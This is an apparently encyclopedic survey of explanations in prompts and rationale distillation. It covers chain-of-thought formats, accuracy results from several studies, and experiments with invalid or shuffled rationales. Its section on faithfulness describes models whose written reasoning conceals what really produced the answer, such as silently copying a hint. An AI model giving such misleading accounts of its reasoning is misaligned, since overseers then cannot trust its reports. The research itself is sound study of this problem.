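# Explanations in prompts and rationale distillation for large language models

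## What are explanations in prompts and rationale distillation?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. It writes by adding one likely word after another. Researchers have found that these models often answer better when written explanations are part of the process. They call such an explanation a *rationale*, meaning text, written by a person or a model, that gives reasons or steps for an answer.

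There are two main ways to use an explanation. A user can put it in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives before it starts writing, alongside examples of solved problems. Or a developer can train a model on it. Most often a large model writes the rationales and a smaller model learns from them, which is called *rationale distillation*. An explanation in a prompt affects the model only while it is in the prompt. Training changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so the effect remains after the explanation is gone.

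### Learning from a prompt and learning by training

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) set out this contrast in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. *Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, and updates its weights. In *few-shot prompting*, also known as in-context learning, the examples go into the prompt and the weights don't change. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 word-pieces at once, which left room for 10 to 100 examples. A solved example in a prompt is called an *exemplar*. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its exemplars or only recognises one it saw in training, and the same question is open for explanations.

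A word problem from *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates most of the definitions. Jesse's room is 11 feet long and 15 feet wide. She has 16 square feet of carpet and wants to know how much more she needs to cover the floor. The floor measures 165 square feet, so she needs 149 more. The paper's rationale only calculates the area, and the subtraction appears only in the answer, which is left as (11 × 15) − 16. With the subtraction written out, the problem can serve as an exemplar in three formats.

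| Format | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| Bare exemplar | The answer is 149. |
| Explain-then-predict | Area is length times width, so the floor measures 11 × 15 = 165 square feet. Jesse has 16, and 165 − 16 = 149. The answer is 149. |
| Predict-then-explain | The answer is 149, because area is length times width, the floor measures 11 × 15 = 165 square feet, Jesse has 16, and 165 − 16 = 149. |

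A new question follows the exemplars, for example about a 9-by-12-foot room that already has 20 square feet of carpet, and the model continues in the exemplars' format. A rationale that the model writes before its answer is called a *chain of thought*. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, preferred this name to "solution" or "explanation" partly because solutions and explanations usually come after the answer.

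An instruction to think step by step can be enough to get a chain of thought without exemplars. Developers now also train *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought without being asked. This *reasoning trace* contains checks, dead ends and corrections. It often sits between special markers so that an application can hide it and show only the answer.

### Why the order matters

The second and third rows of the table contain the same reasons and number in a different order. The order is a matter of style for a human reader, but it determines what the answer can depend on when a model writes from left to right.

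The probability of a whole text, as Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set it out, is a product with one factor for each *token* (a word or piece of a word), and each factor depends only on the tokens before it. Let E stand for the exemplars, x for the new question, r for the rationale that the model writes and a for its answer. The two orders then split the same text differently:

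Explain-then-predict: Pr(r, a | E, x) = Pr(r | E, x) × Pr(a | E, x, r)

Predict-then-explain: Pr(a, r | E, x) = Pr(a | E, x) × Pr(r | E, x, a)

In the upper line, a is conditioned on r. When the model has to produce "149", its context already contains "165 − 16", so only a subtraction is left. In the lower line, the model has to get from the question to 149 using only the computation it can do before it writes the answer. The multiplication it writes out afterwards comes too late to help produce or correct that answer.

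Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, use these two names for the formats and make the same point, but only for models that pick the most likely token at each step and keep it, as theirs did. If a program compared whole continuations before choosing one, the rationale could affect the answer. They also note that E, which appears in both lines, contains the exemplars' rationales. A predict-then-explain prompt can therefore still produce a different answer from a prompt with bare exemplars, even though the model's own rationale comes too late to affect the answer.

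In explain-then-predict, the answer can depend on the explanation, but nothing in the formula forces Pr(a | E, x, r) to differ from Pr(a | E, x). A language model still has the question in view when it answers after its own chain of thought, so it may write out a calculation and then give the answer it would have given anyway. An older system called ExplainThenPredict, from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), prevented this by using two separate networks. One wrote an explanation, and the other had to choose the answer from the explanation alone.

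### From human rationales to a teacher's

A prompt needs only a handful of rationales, and Wei and colleagues wrote eight by hand for most of their arithmetic tests. Training needs far more. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 crowd workers to explain the labels in a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each label states whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The workers had to highlight the decisive words before writing an explanation. Even so, 11% of the explanations were empty templates such as "this sentence implies that one", and the team had to collect them again.

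Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, judged it infeasible to build such a collection for every interesting problem, and had a model write the rationales instead. Their method starts from a few exemplars with rationales. The model attempts a large set of questions with known answers, and is then trained on the rationales that end in the right answer. When an attempt fails, they give the model the correct answer and it tries again to write a rationale that leads there, called an *answer-conditioned rationale*. They then delete the hint, so the training text reads as though the model had reasoned from the question alone.

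In *STaR*, one model both writes the rationales and trains on them. Rationale distillation usually divides these roles between a *teacher*, the model that writes the training text, and a *student*, the model that trains on it. This is mostly because large models are expensive to run. Hsieh and colleagues estimated that running a single model of GPT-3's size took at least 350 gigabytes of GPU memory. Plain distillation trains the student on the teacher's answers alone. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual two-stage procedure for distillation with rationales. First, the teacher writes a rationale and an answer for each question in a set, and the developer keeps only the items whose answer matches the known one. Then the developer fine-tunes the student to produce the rationale and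 the answer from the question.

The filter checks only the final answer, not the steps. If the teacher added 16 instead of subtracting it in the carpet problem, it would get 181, and the filter would discard its text. But the filter would keep a text containing two errors that cancelled out, because the final answer would still be 149.

In one variant, Hsieh and colleagues train the student on the answer and the rationale as separate tasks, so that it can later answer without writing any reasons. In that design, the rationale can affect the answer only through the student's weights. In another variant, *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it by supplying its own probabilities for each next token. If a student starts the carpet problem with 11 + 15 = 26, a fixed set of good solutions doesn't show how to continue from that mistake, but a teacher that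 reads the student's line can give higher probability to tokens that correct it. This method requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models often withhold. Kajitsuka and colleagues give that as one reason why most distillation of this kind uses the teacher's written text.

### Four properties that can come apart

Suppose a student now answers the carpet problem and gives the reasons in the table's second row. If we call this a good explanation, we could mean at least four different properties.

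*Plausibility* is how convincing a rationale seems to a reader, whatever determined the answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it similarly, as persuasiveness regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

*Trace validity* is whether the steps are correct, regardless of the final answer. For the carpet problem, anyone who can multiply can check it without access to the model.

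*Reliance* is how much changing or removing the rationale affects the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether the model needs its chain of thought at all from whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next. To test the first, a researcher can delete the calculation and check whether the model still answers 149. To test the second, the researcher can change 165 to 155 and check whether the answer drops to 139.

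*Faithfulness* is the extent to which a rationale reports what actually determined the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished it from plausibility and argued that it is a matter of degree, because any readable account of a network's computation is an approximation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, likewise require a rationale to identify the causes that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer, but not to list every internal operation.

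Barez and colleagues also include soundness, roughly trace validity, among their criteria for a faithful rationale, but they concede that a model can itself reason incorrectly. This seems a good reason to keep soundness separate from faithfulness, because a faithful report of bad reasoning will contain the bad reasoning. Camburu likewise warns against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for the task, in a definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes.

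Four invented runs of the carpet problem show how the properties separate.

| What happens | Steps valid? | Reliance | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes 11 × 15 = 165 and 165 − 16 = 149, and gets its answer from those lines | Yes | High | Yes |
| The model writes 165 + 16 = 181 and gets its answer, 181, from that line | No | High | Yes |
| A note in the prompt gives the answer as 149. The model copies it, after writing the correct calculation | Yes | None | No |
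| The model writes 11 × 15 = 155, then 165 − 16 = 149 | No | None on the faulty line | Only in part |

The first and third runs print exactly the same rationale, so the two rationales are equally valid and equally plausible to any reader. Only one of them gives the actual source of the answer, and a reader can't tell which from the text. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility and should not be used to judge its faithfulness. They had in mind a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with persuasive reasons that played no part in producing the prediction.

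A model's use of a hint is easier to detect when the hint is wrong. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a triangle has sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres, and the prompt gives their sum as 32. A model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from, but the error is visible because the sides add up to 30. A correct hint leaves no such error, so someone has to change the note from 149 to 139 and check whether the answer follows the note or the arithmetic.

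Reliance can overstate or understate faithfulness, although it seems a natural stand-in because experimenters can measure it. Suppose the model takes 149 from the note, builds a calculation that ends in 149, and then takes its answer from the last line. Editing that line changes the answer, so reliance is high. But the number came from the note, which the rationale never mentions. *RFEval* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the output is consistent with itself and the stated reasoning causally influences what follows, and this run would seem to meet both conditions.

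The opposite error, judging a faithful explanation unfaithful, is also possible. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) treats a changed answer after a step is removed as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It also points out that a model with several independent routes to an answer would seem not to use its steps even if it did, so a changed answer doesn't seem to be necessary either. Predict-then-explain is the limiting case. A rationale written after the answer has no influence on it, but may accurately describe a multiplication and a subtraction that the network carried out internally.

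Distillation adds a further gap, because the student imitates text that is at best a record of how the teacher reached 149. From many such texts, the student might learn to multiply the sides and subtract the carpet already there, for a room of any size. Or it might learn what solutions to carpet problems look like and get its numbers some other way. Exemplars in a prompt raise the same doubt on a smaller scale, since a model can copy their layout without using their reasoning. Both uses therefore raise the question of what the model takes from the explanation.

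## When do explanations in a prompt make answers more accurate?

An exemplar with a rationale can look very useful or nearly useless, depending on the prompt it is compared with. In 2022, researchers mostly compared it with an exemplar without a rationale. By 2025, they usually compared it with a one-line instruction to reason step by step, with no exemplars. The models had also changed, so the early and recent studies measure somewhat different things.

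### Large gains on arithmetic in 2022

Wei and colleagues put solved problems in front of each test question, once with only the answers and once with a rationale before each answer. Their hardest arithmetic test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that typically take three or four steps. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, solved 17.9% of them when the solved problems gave only answers and 56.9% when they included rationales. The table compares PaLM with OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the largest GPT-3 model in the experiments.

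| Accuracy (%) | PaLM, bare | PaLM, with rationales | GPT-3, bare | GPT-3, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 17.9 | 56.9 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| MultiArith (several steps) | 42.2 | 94.7 | 33.8 | 91.7 |
| SingleOp (one step) | 94.1 | 94.1 | 90.9 | 88.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that combine facts) | 68.6 | 77.8 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| CSQA (commonsense, multiple choice) | 78.1 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 73.5 |

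The rationales helped most on multi-step problems that the models mostly got wrong without them. On one-step problems, PaLM had little room to improve, and GPT-3 got slightly worse. GPT-3 also lost six points on CSQA, a drop that Wei and colleagues did not explain.

Smaller models often did worse with rationales. The 8-billion-weight version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K, and a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought, and concluded that the method only helps at around 100 billion weights. In the same paper, however, PaLM with 62 billion weights improved from 9.6% to 29.9%, which doesn't quite fit that threshold, and later models don't fit it at all.

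The rationale also had to come before the answer to improve accuracy. LaMDA with 137 billion weights solved 6.5% of GSM8K after exemplars without rationales, 14.3% with the rationale first and 6.1% with the rationale last. If rationales helped only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, they should have helped in either position, so Wei and colleagues took this as evidence that the model used the steps it wrote. Replacing the rationale with a row of dots gave 6.4%, and replacing it with an equation alone gave 5.4%. The equation did nearly as well as a full rationale on ASDiv, an easier collection, and they suspected that GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation in one step.

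Results also varied with who wrote the rationales. In one task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people each flipped it or left it alone. LaMDA scored 99.6% with one writer's rationales and 71.4% with another's, compared with about 50% when the examples had no rationales. For reversing a list of five items, two researchers couldn't write rationales that worked, but a third could.

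### Mixed results on questions about a text

Ye and Durrett tested whether the gains extend to reasoning about a text in the prompt. They took 250 test items from each of three datasets:

- Synth, which they built themselves, gives a list of short facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and asks who hangs out with a student. The explanation repeats the two facts that matter.
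- AdvHotpot has questions that require two paragraphs to answer, plus two paragraphs meant to mislead. Ye and Durrett wrote explanations for the exemplars by hand.
- e-SNLI is the collection of sentence pairs with crowd workers' explanations.

The experiments used OPT, the original GPT-3, InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) and text-davinci-002. OpenAI had further trained the last two on instructions and human annotations. Each prompt held as many examples as would fit, from 6 for AdvHotpot to 32 for e-SNLI. The accuracy figures are averages over three to five random sets of examples.

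| Model | Format | Synth | AdvHotpot | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Bare exemplars | 40.5 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| | Explain-then-predict | 29.6 | 52.6 | 39.3 |
| | Predict-then-explain | 40.2 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | Bare exemplars | 49.5 | 49.1 | 43.3 |
| | Explain-then-predict | 47.1 | 54.1 | 40.4 |
| | Predict-then-explain | 51.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | Bare exemplars | 54.8 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
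| | Explain-then-predict | 58.5 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| | Predict-then-explain | 53.6 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | Bare exemplars | 72.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| | Explain-then-predict | 86.9 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| | Predict-then-explain | 81.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |

Explain-then-predict beat bare exemplars in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and predict-then-explain in 5. The largest loss was InstructGPT's on e-SNLI, from 56.8 to 41.8 with the explanation first, on a task with three possible labels. With the explanation last, the same model rose to 59.4. That gain is only about as large as the variation between sets of exemplars, but the loss is several times larger. (The paper's running text attributes the 56.8 and 59.4 to AdvHotpot. Its table of results and a later experiment both place them under e-SNLI.)

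Only text-davinci-002 gained on all three datasets with the explanation first, most clearly on Synth, where it went from 72.0 to 86.9. It also reached 81.1 on Synth with the explanation last, so the rationales in the exemplars must have helped by themselves. The same GPT-3 model also gained a lot in Wei and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. OpenAI had not published how it differed from InstructGPT, and Ye and Durrett declined to draw scientific conclusions from its results.

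They suggested that their other results were much weaker than the arithmetic ones because the tasks were of a different kind. Adding numbers or running a program breaks down into steps that each make the next one easier. Answering a question about a text depends more on finding the right sentences, and a model that finds the wrong ones can still write a tidy explanation.

### Using a bad explanation to spot a wrong answer

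Ye and Durrett then checked the explanations in two ways. An explanation was *consistent* if a reader would draw the model's answer from it, and *factual* if it agreed with the text in the prompt. On AdvHotpot with the explanation first, 91.2% of InstructGPT's explanations were consistent and 79.6% were factual. On Synth with the explanation last, the figures were 95.2% and 51.6%. A user would therefore often see an explanation that supports the answer but misreports the text. But on Synth with the explanation first, three of the four models wrote factual explanations more often than consistent ones.

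An explanation written after the answer comes too late to help the model, but it can evidently still help someone check the answer. When InstructGPT answered Synth questions before explaining, 89.6% of its answers were either right with a factual explanation or wrong with a nonfactual one. A program can check the facts in Synth by matching sentences, so Ye and Durrett went through the model's five most likely answers in order and took the first one with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

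The other datasets don't allow exact matching, so the researchers measured how many of the explanation's words also appeared in the text. They combined this score with the model's probabilities in a small linear formula, fitted on extra labelled examples. On e-SNLI with 128 labels, this formula reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for a formula that used only the probabilities and 56.8% for prompting with examples that had no explanations. On AdvHotpot, the score helped identify questions the model should decline to answer.

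### How a scoring rule inflated the benefit

Newer models write out their steps without seeing any exemplars. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether exemplars with rationales still help such models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and to put the final answer in a box (formatting code around the number), so the study compared that instruction with and without exemplars.

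On GSM8K, the instruction alone did badly at first because of how answers were scored. Widely used evaluation programs took the last number in a model's output as its answer. In one case, a model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the program recorded 12. Models given exemplars learned to end their outputs in a format that suited the program, which looked like better reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues read the number from the box instead, the instruction alone beat all the prompts with exemplars. In that first comparison, they corrected only the scores for the instruction-only prompt, but in later comparisons they corrected the scores for every prompt.

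Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, give the clearest measurement of this artefact. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, exemplars from GSM8K that mark the final answer with a row of hash signs, and counted only answers in the same format. With one exemplar, 96.5% of the outputs had no valid answer and accuracy was 3.0%. When they asked the model to state just the final number from the same solutions, accuracy was 86.9%. With 16 exemplars, accuracy rose to 81.1% under the strict format rule but fell slightly, to 84.5%, with the follow-up question, so the large gain under the strict rule did not come from better solutions.

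Cheng and colleagues also masked parts of the exemplars with "xxx", still using the uncorrected scoring. They masked first the question, then the question and the solution but not the closing phrase "So the answer is", and finally everything. Accuracy fell at each stage, and with everything masked it was the same as with the instruction alone. Exemplars with only the closing phrase left kept some of the benefit, as one would expect if models mainly learn from exemplars how to present an answer.

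### Strong models and weak models

With the scoring corrected, Cheng and colleagues chose eight exemplars by each of seven methods, from random choice to elaborate searches for complex or varied problems. Strong models, such as the larger ones in the Qwen2.5 series, mostly scored the same or worse with the exemplars than with the instruction alone. A few combinations scored higher, some by only about 0.2 points. Exemplars with solutions by the more capable models Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1 generally led to higher scores than ordinary exemplars, but seldom to higher scores than the instruction alone.

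Damaging the exemplars also made little difference. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half the words with "XXX", shuffled all the words or replaced every word, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models hardly fell in most settings. The 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced. They also found that the models gave the exemplars little attention, which is the weight a model places on earlier tokens. They concluded that strong models tend to ignore the exemplars.

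"Ignore" seems too strong, given another of their results. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without exemplars and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 of the same problems wrong both times. Adding the exemplars turned 92 wrong answers into right ones and 91 right answers into wrong ones, so they clearly affected what the model wrote. Perhaps any change to the prompt would change the answers to borderline problems in this way.

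Exemplars still clearly raised the accuracy of three weaker models: Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and first Qwen 7B. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with the instruction alone, although it is far smaller than the two older models, so size can't explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues suspect that recent models saw so many worked solutions in training that a few more in the prompt add nothing.

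In one of their baselines, Pushkin and colleagues gave the model only the question, without an instruction. They averaged results over ten random draws of exemplars for three models from 2024: Mathstral, which Mistral trained specifically for mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The table shows the best result in each category across all numbers of exemplars and methods of reading the answer.

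| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | GSM8K exemplars | Exemplars the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Adding the dataset's own exemplars to the prompt lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost ten points and Qwen's by one. (The paper's text gives Qwen's best result with these exemplars as 83.4%, a loss of five points, but its table contains the higher figure used here.) The exemplars raised Llama's accuracy by thirteen points over the bare question, and a five-word phrase raised it slightly more.

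An example in the paper suggests why Llama needed some prompting. In a problem about mixing fruit drinks, it began with "16 liters", worked its way to the correct 15, and then returned to its first answer. Llama used this predict-then-explain order without being asked to. Either an exemplar or the phrase "Let's think step by step" can get it to calculate first. Mathstral already calculates first, so it gains little from the exemplars and has to imitate a style that isn't its own. Pushkin and colleagues call this a trade-off between guidance and distraction. The last column, where each model's exemplars are its own correct solutions written after the phrase, is consistent with this. These exemplars lowered Mathstral's score by less than a point and gave the other two models their best scores.

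### Why solved examples can hurt reasoning models

Reasoning models are the extreme case, and OpenAI advises users not to give chain-of-thought prompts to its own. One possible reason is that ordinary exemplars are worse than what these models write themselves. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help* with much better exemplars. For each test question, they searched a collection of 114,000 problems for the most similar ones and put these in the prompt with full reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1. They tested five models from the Qwen3 series and from models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

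Every model did worse with exemplars, and adding more exemplars lowered scores further. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, scores fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one exemplar and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they fell by 1 to 5 points with one exemplar and by 4 to 8 with three.

Wang and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that a model treats a similar question as the same question. In a chemistry case, the exemplar and the test question both asked for compounds "in order", and the model applied the exemplar's rule about one type of reaction to a problem about another. The second is that a model fails to extract a useful method and adapt it. One exemplar listed every pair of neighbours that a rule forbade. The test question concerned a row of chairs in which no occupied chair may have both its neighbours occupied,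 so the model should have listed forbidden groups of three. Instead, it ruled out any two adjacent chairs being occupied. This error could just as well be an example of the first cause, and the evidence for both causes consists of individual cases like these, so it's hard to say how much of the loss each one explains.

In explain-then-predict, both the trace r and the answer a depend on the exemplars E, so the first repair they tried was to remove the answer's direct dependence on E. The model wrote its trace with the exemplar in view, then answered from the question x and the trace alone. This changes the answer's probability from Pr(a | E, x, r) to Pr(a | x, r), and the model can no longer copy the exemplar's conclusion directly into its answer. The repair recovered part of the loss but still did worse than using no exemplar, so some of the harm must already be in the trace.

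Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the exemplar's trace away from the trace that the model writes for the new question:

1. The model compares the two questions without solving the new one.
2. It reads the exemplar's solution and lists the strategies that should carry over.
3. It solves the new question with this list, without seeing the exemplar's solution.

In an extended version, the model also criticises and revises its trace up to three times. On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 42.0% with no exemplar, 48.0% with the basic method and 51.3% with the extended one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from 34% to 48% with the basic method.

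The method also makes the model do more work, so these gains don't all come from the exemplars. Wang and colleagues compared it with majority voting, in which a model solves the question several times and gives its most common answer. With three votes, the 7-billion-weight model scored 46.7%, close to the 48.0% it scored with the basic method. Across the three open models compared, the basic method led by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME. The competition has 30 problems and they ran each test five times, so the lead amounts to two to four answers out of 150. On GPQA, the lead was 0.2 points or less. Thirty-two votes beat the extended method on AIME for all three models. The method seems to remove the harm that exemplars cause, but there is much less evidence that the exemplars then improve accuracy.

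### Task type and model strength

In mathematics, a recent model needs exemplars mainly to learn the answer format, and a plain instruction is usually enough for that. When Pushkin and colleagues described the required format in words alongside a single exemplar, Qwen's share of invalid answers dropped from 96.5% to 0.7%. Leaving solved problems out of the prompt is the safer default for a reasoning model.

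The evidence for classification looks more favourable. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared exemplars with and without explanations on six benchmarks and four models. Explanations often raised accuracy on classification-style tasks, while on mathematics the effect depended on the model and on who had written them. Explanations written by a separate language model often worked well and were competitive with human ones, and a developer can reduce costs by generating them once and reusing them for any model. These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because the baseline was again exemplars without explanations, but they leave open whether an instruction to reason would have done as well without any exemplars. InstructGPT's fifteen-point loss on e-SNLI is a good reason to test both orders before choosing one.

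Weak models can gain the most from exemplars with rationales, but confusing exemplars also hurt them the most. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports an experiment on logic problems in which researchers added distracting material to the exemplars and shuffled their premises, but left the rationales and answers correct. On the hardest problems, accuracy dropped by 9.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, while stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their normal accuracy. Developers using small models therefore need exemplars with clear questions as well as correct rationales.

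## What does a model take from the explanations in its prompt?

A good exemplar's rationale addresses the exemplar's question, has its steps in order, uses valid reasoning and ends in the right answer. To find out which of these properties matter, researchers damage one of them in every exemplar, leave the others alone as far as they can, and measure how accuracy changes on new questions. They do the same to the rationales that student models train on. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the damaged property was important. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the model may do equally well without exemplars.

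### Damaging one property at a time

Most later experiments of this kind build on *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022), which divides each rationale into two components. *Bridging objects* are the things a model has to work through to reach the answer, which in arithmetic are numbers and equations. *Language templates* are the words around them. In one of the paper's eight arithmetic exemplars, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the model must work out how many remain. In the rationale, "32 + 42 = 74" is a bridging object, and the words that present 74 as the total are part of the template.

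A component has *relevance* if it uses the numbers, people and things in its own exemplar's question, and *coherence* if no step comes before something it depends on. To remove relevance, the researchers replaced the question's numbers with random ones and recalculated the later steps, or took the wording from a different problem's rationale. To remove coherence, they shuffled the numbers or the phrases.

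They wrote the invalid rationales by hand. Each starts by restating facts from the question, but the reasoning that follows is nonsense. The rationale for Leah's problem calculates that her sister has 10 more chocolates than she does, adds the 35 they ate to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39, the correct answer. Seven of the eight invalid rationales reach the right answer this way.

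The table shows how text-davinci-002 did on 800 GSM8K questions with each set of exemplars.

| Rationales in the exemplars | Leah's chocolates | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 15.4 |
| Valid | 32 + 42 = 74 in total, 74 − 35 = 39 left | 48.5 |
| Invalid | 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, 10 + 35 = 45, 45 − 6 = 39 left | 39.5 |
| Numbers out of order | Leah had 74 and her sister 32, 74 − 35 = 39 in total, 42 left | 35.8 |
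| Words out of order | 42 left after eating 32, Leah had 74 originally, 39 in total | 25.8 |
| Both out of order | 32 left after eating 74, Leah had 39 originally, 42 in total | 23.1 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 19 + 31 = 50 in total, 50 − 29 = 21 left | 27.5 |
| Irrelevant words | Patricia's hair must reach 32 + 42 = 74 inches, so it must grow 39 more | 32.8 |
| Both irrelevant | Patricia's hair must reach 19 + 31 = 50 inches, so it must grow 21 more | 11.0 |

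The model seems to have copied irrelevance and disorder from its exemplars, but not invalid logic. Completely irrelevant rationales were worse than none. When Wang and colleagues read 20 of the outputs that followed such rationales, 15 contained reasoning unrelated to the question, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers on buses. Exemplars with their words out of order led to disordered reasoning in 14 of 20 outputs. After seeing invalid exemplars, the model almost always reasoned validly when it answered correctly, and it made the same kinds of mistakes as before when it answered wrongly.

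The irrelevant numbers also changed the exemplars' answers, in Leah's case from 39 to 21, so some of the damage in those two conditions may come from wrong answers rather than from irrelevance itself.

### Do exemplars teach reasoning or elicit it?

Wang and colleagues concluded that the model learned little about how to reason from its exemplars and had mostly acquired that ability in *pretraining*, the initial training on large amounts of text. The exemplars mainly specified that the output should be step by step, in order and about the question. If the model had learned its reasoning from the exemplars, bad exemplars should have taught it to reason badly. Wang and colleagues did not rule out that a model could learn to reason from a prompt, but they denied that success on familiar tasks like these establishes it.

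Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained on arithmetic with chains of thought, fits this account best. It scored 63.8% with valid rationales, 64.4% with invalid ones and 64.5% with completely irrelevant ones, but only 21.8% with exemplars that had no rationales. Apparently, anything that looked like worked steps was enough to make this model reason, regardless of the content.

Valid reasoning in the exemplars clearly helped text-davinci-002 somewhat. Its accuracy with invalid exemplars was about 81% of its accuracy with valid ones, but that ratio overstates how well the invalid rationales worked, because the model already scored 15.4% without any rationales. Valid rationales added 33.1 points to that score and invalid ones added 24.1, or 73% as much. The model also got 196 questions right with only one of the two prompts, 134 with the valid exemplars and 62 with the invalid ones.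 Wang and colleagues cite the 62 as evidence that validity and performance aren't strongly connected, but a split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance.

The invalid rationales also kept the question's numbers, its topic, a sensible order and usually the right answer. The experiment therefore tests the effect of logical validity, not of rationale content in general.

Later models lost less from invalid reasoning. With text-davinci-003, the successor of text-davinci-002, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 51.5%. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT scored 79.2% with the same invalid exemplars and 77.3% with valid ones, while GPT-4 scored 89.5% and 89.8%. Neither model showed the earlier nine-point loss. We would expect this if exemplars only elicit reasoning, but also if these models no longer needed exemplars to reason. Cheng and colleagues found something close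 to the second case with Qwen2.5, where neither adding exemplars nor scrambling them changed much. Relevance still mattered for text-davinci-003, which dropped to 16.2% with completely irrelevant rationales, about the same as with bare exemplars.

One objection to the original result was that it covered only a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average person. One of their invalid exemplars evaluates a true/false expression by arguing that English forbids double negatives, so "not not True" becomes "not True". On average across the tasks, invalid rationales did nearly as well as valid ones and better than bare exemplars, although results varied widely between tasks. The researchers could afford to test only one model,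 OpenAI's Codex, which had been trained heavily on code.

They also found errors in the published "valid" exemplars for at least three of the tasks, which the original authors confirmed. One exemplar changed −41 to −61 partway through a multiplication and still arrived at 123, the right answer for −41. So earlier gains from supposedly valid rationales had come partly from invalid ones.

### Mixing up questions, rationales and answers

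An experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, seems to contradict all this. The paper is mainly about Auto-CoT, a method in which the model writes its own exemplars, but for this experiment the researchers took handwritten exemplars for MultiArith and shuffled the questions, the rationales or the answers among them. The model was again text-davinci-002.

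| What they shuffled | Does the rationale fit the question? | Does the answer fit the rationale? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | 91.7 |
| Questions | No | Yes | 73.8 |
| Rationales | No | No | 43.8 |
| Answers | Yes | No | 17.0 |

The same model scored 78.7% with no exemplars and only the instruction "Let's think step by step", so all three kinds of shuffling gave worse results than the instruction alone.

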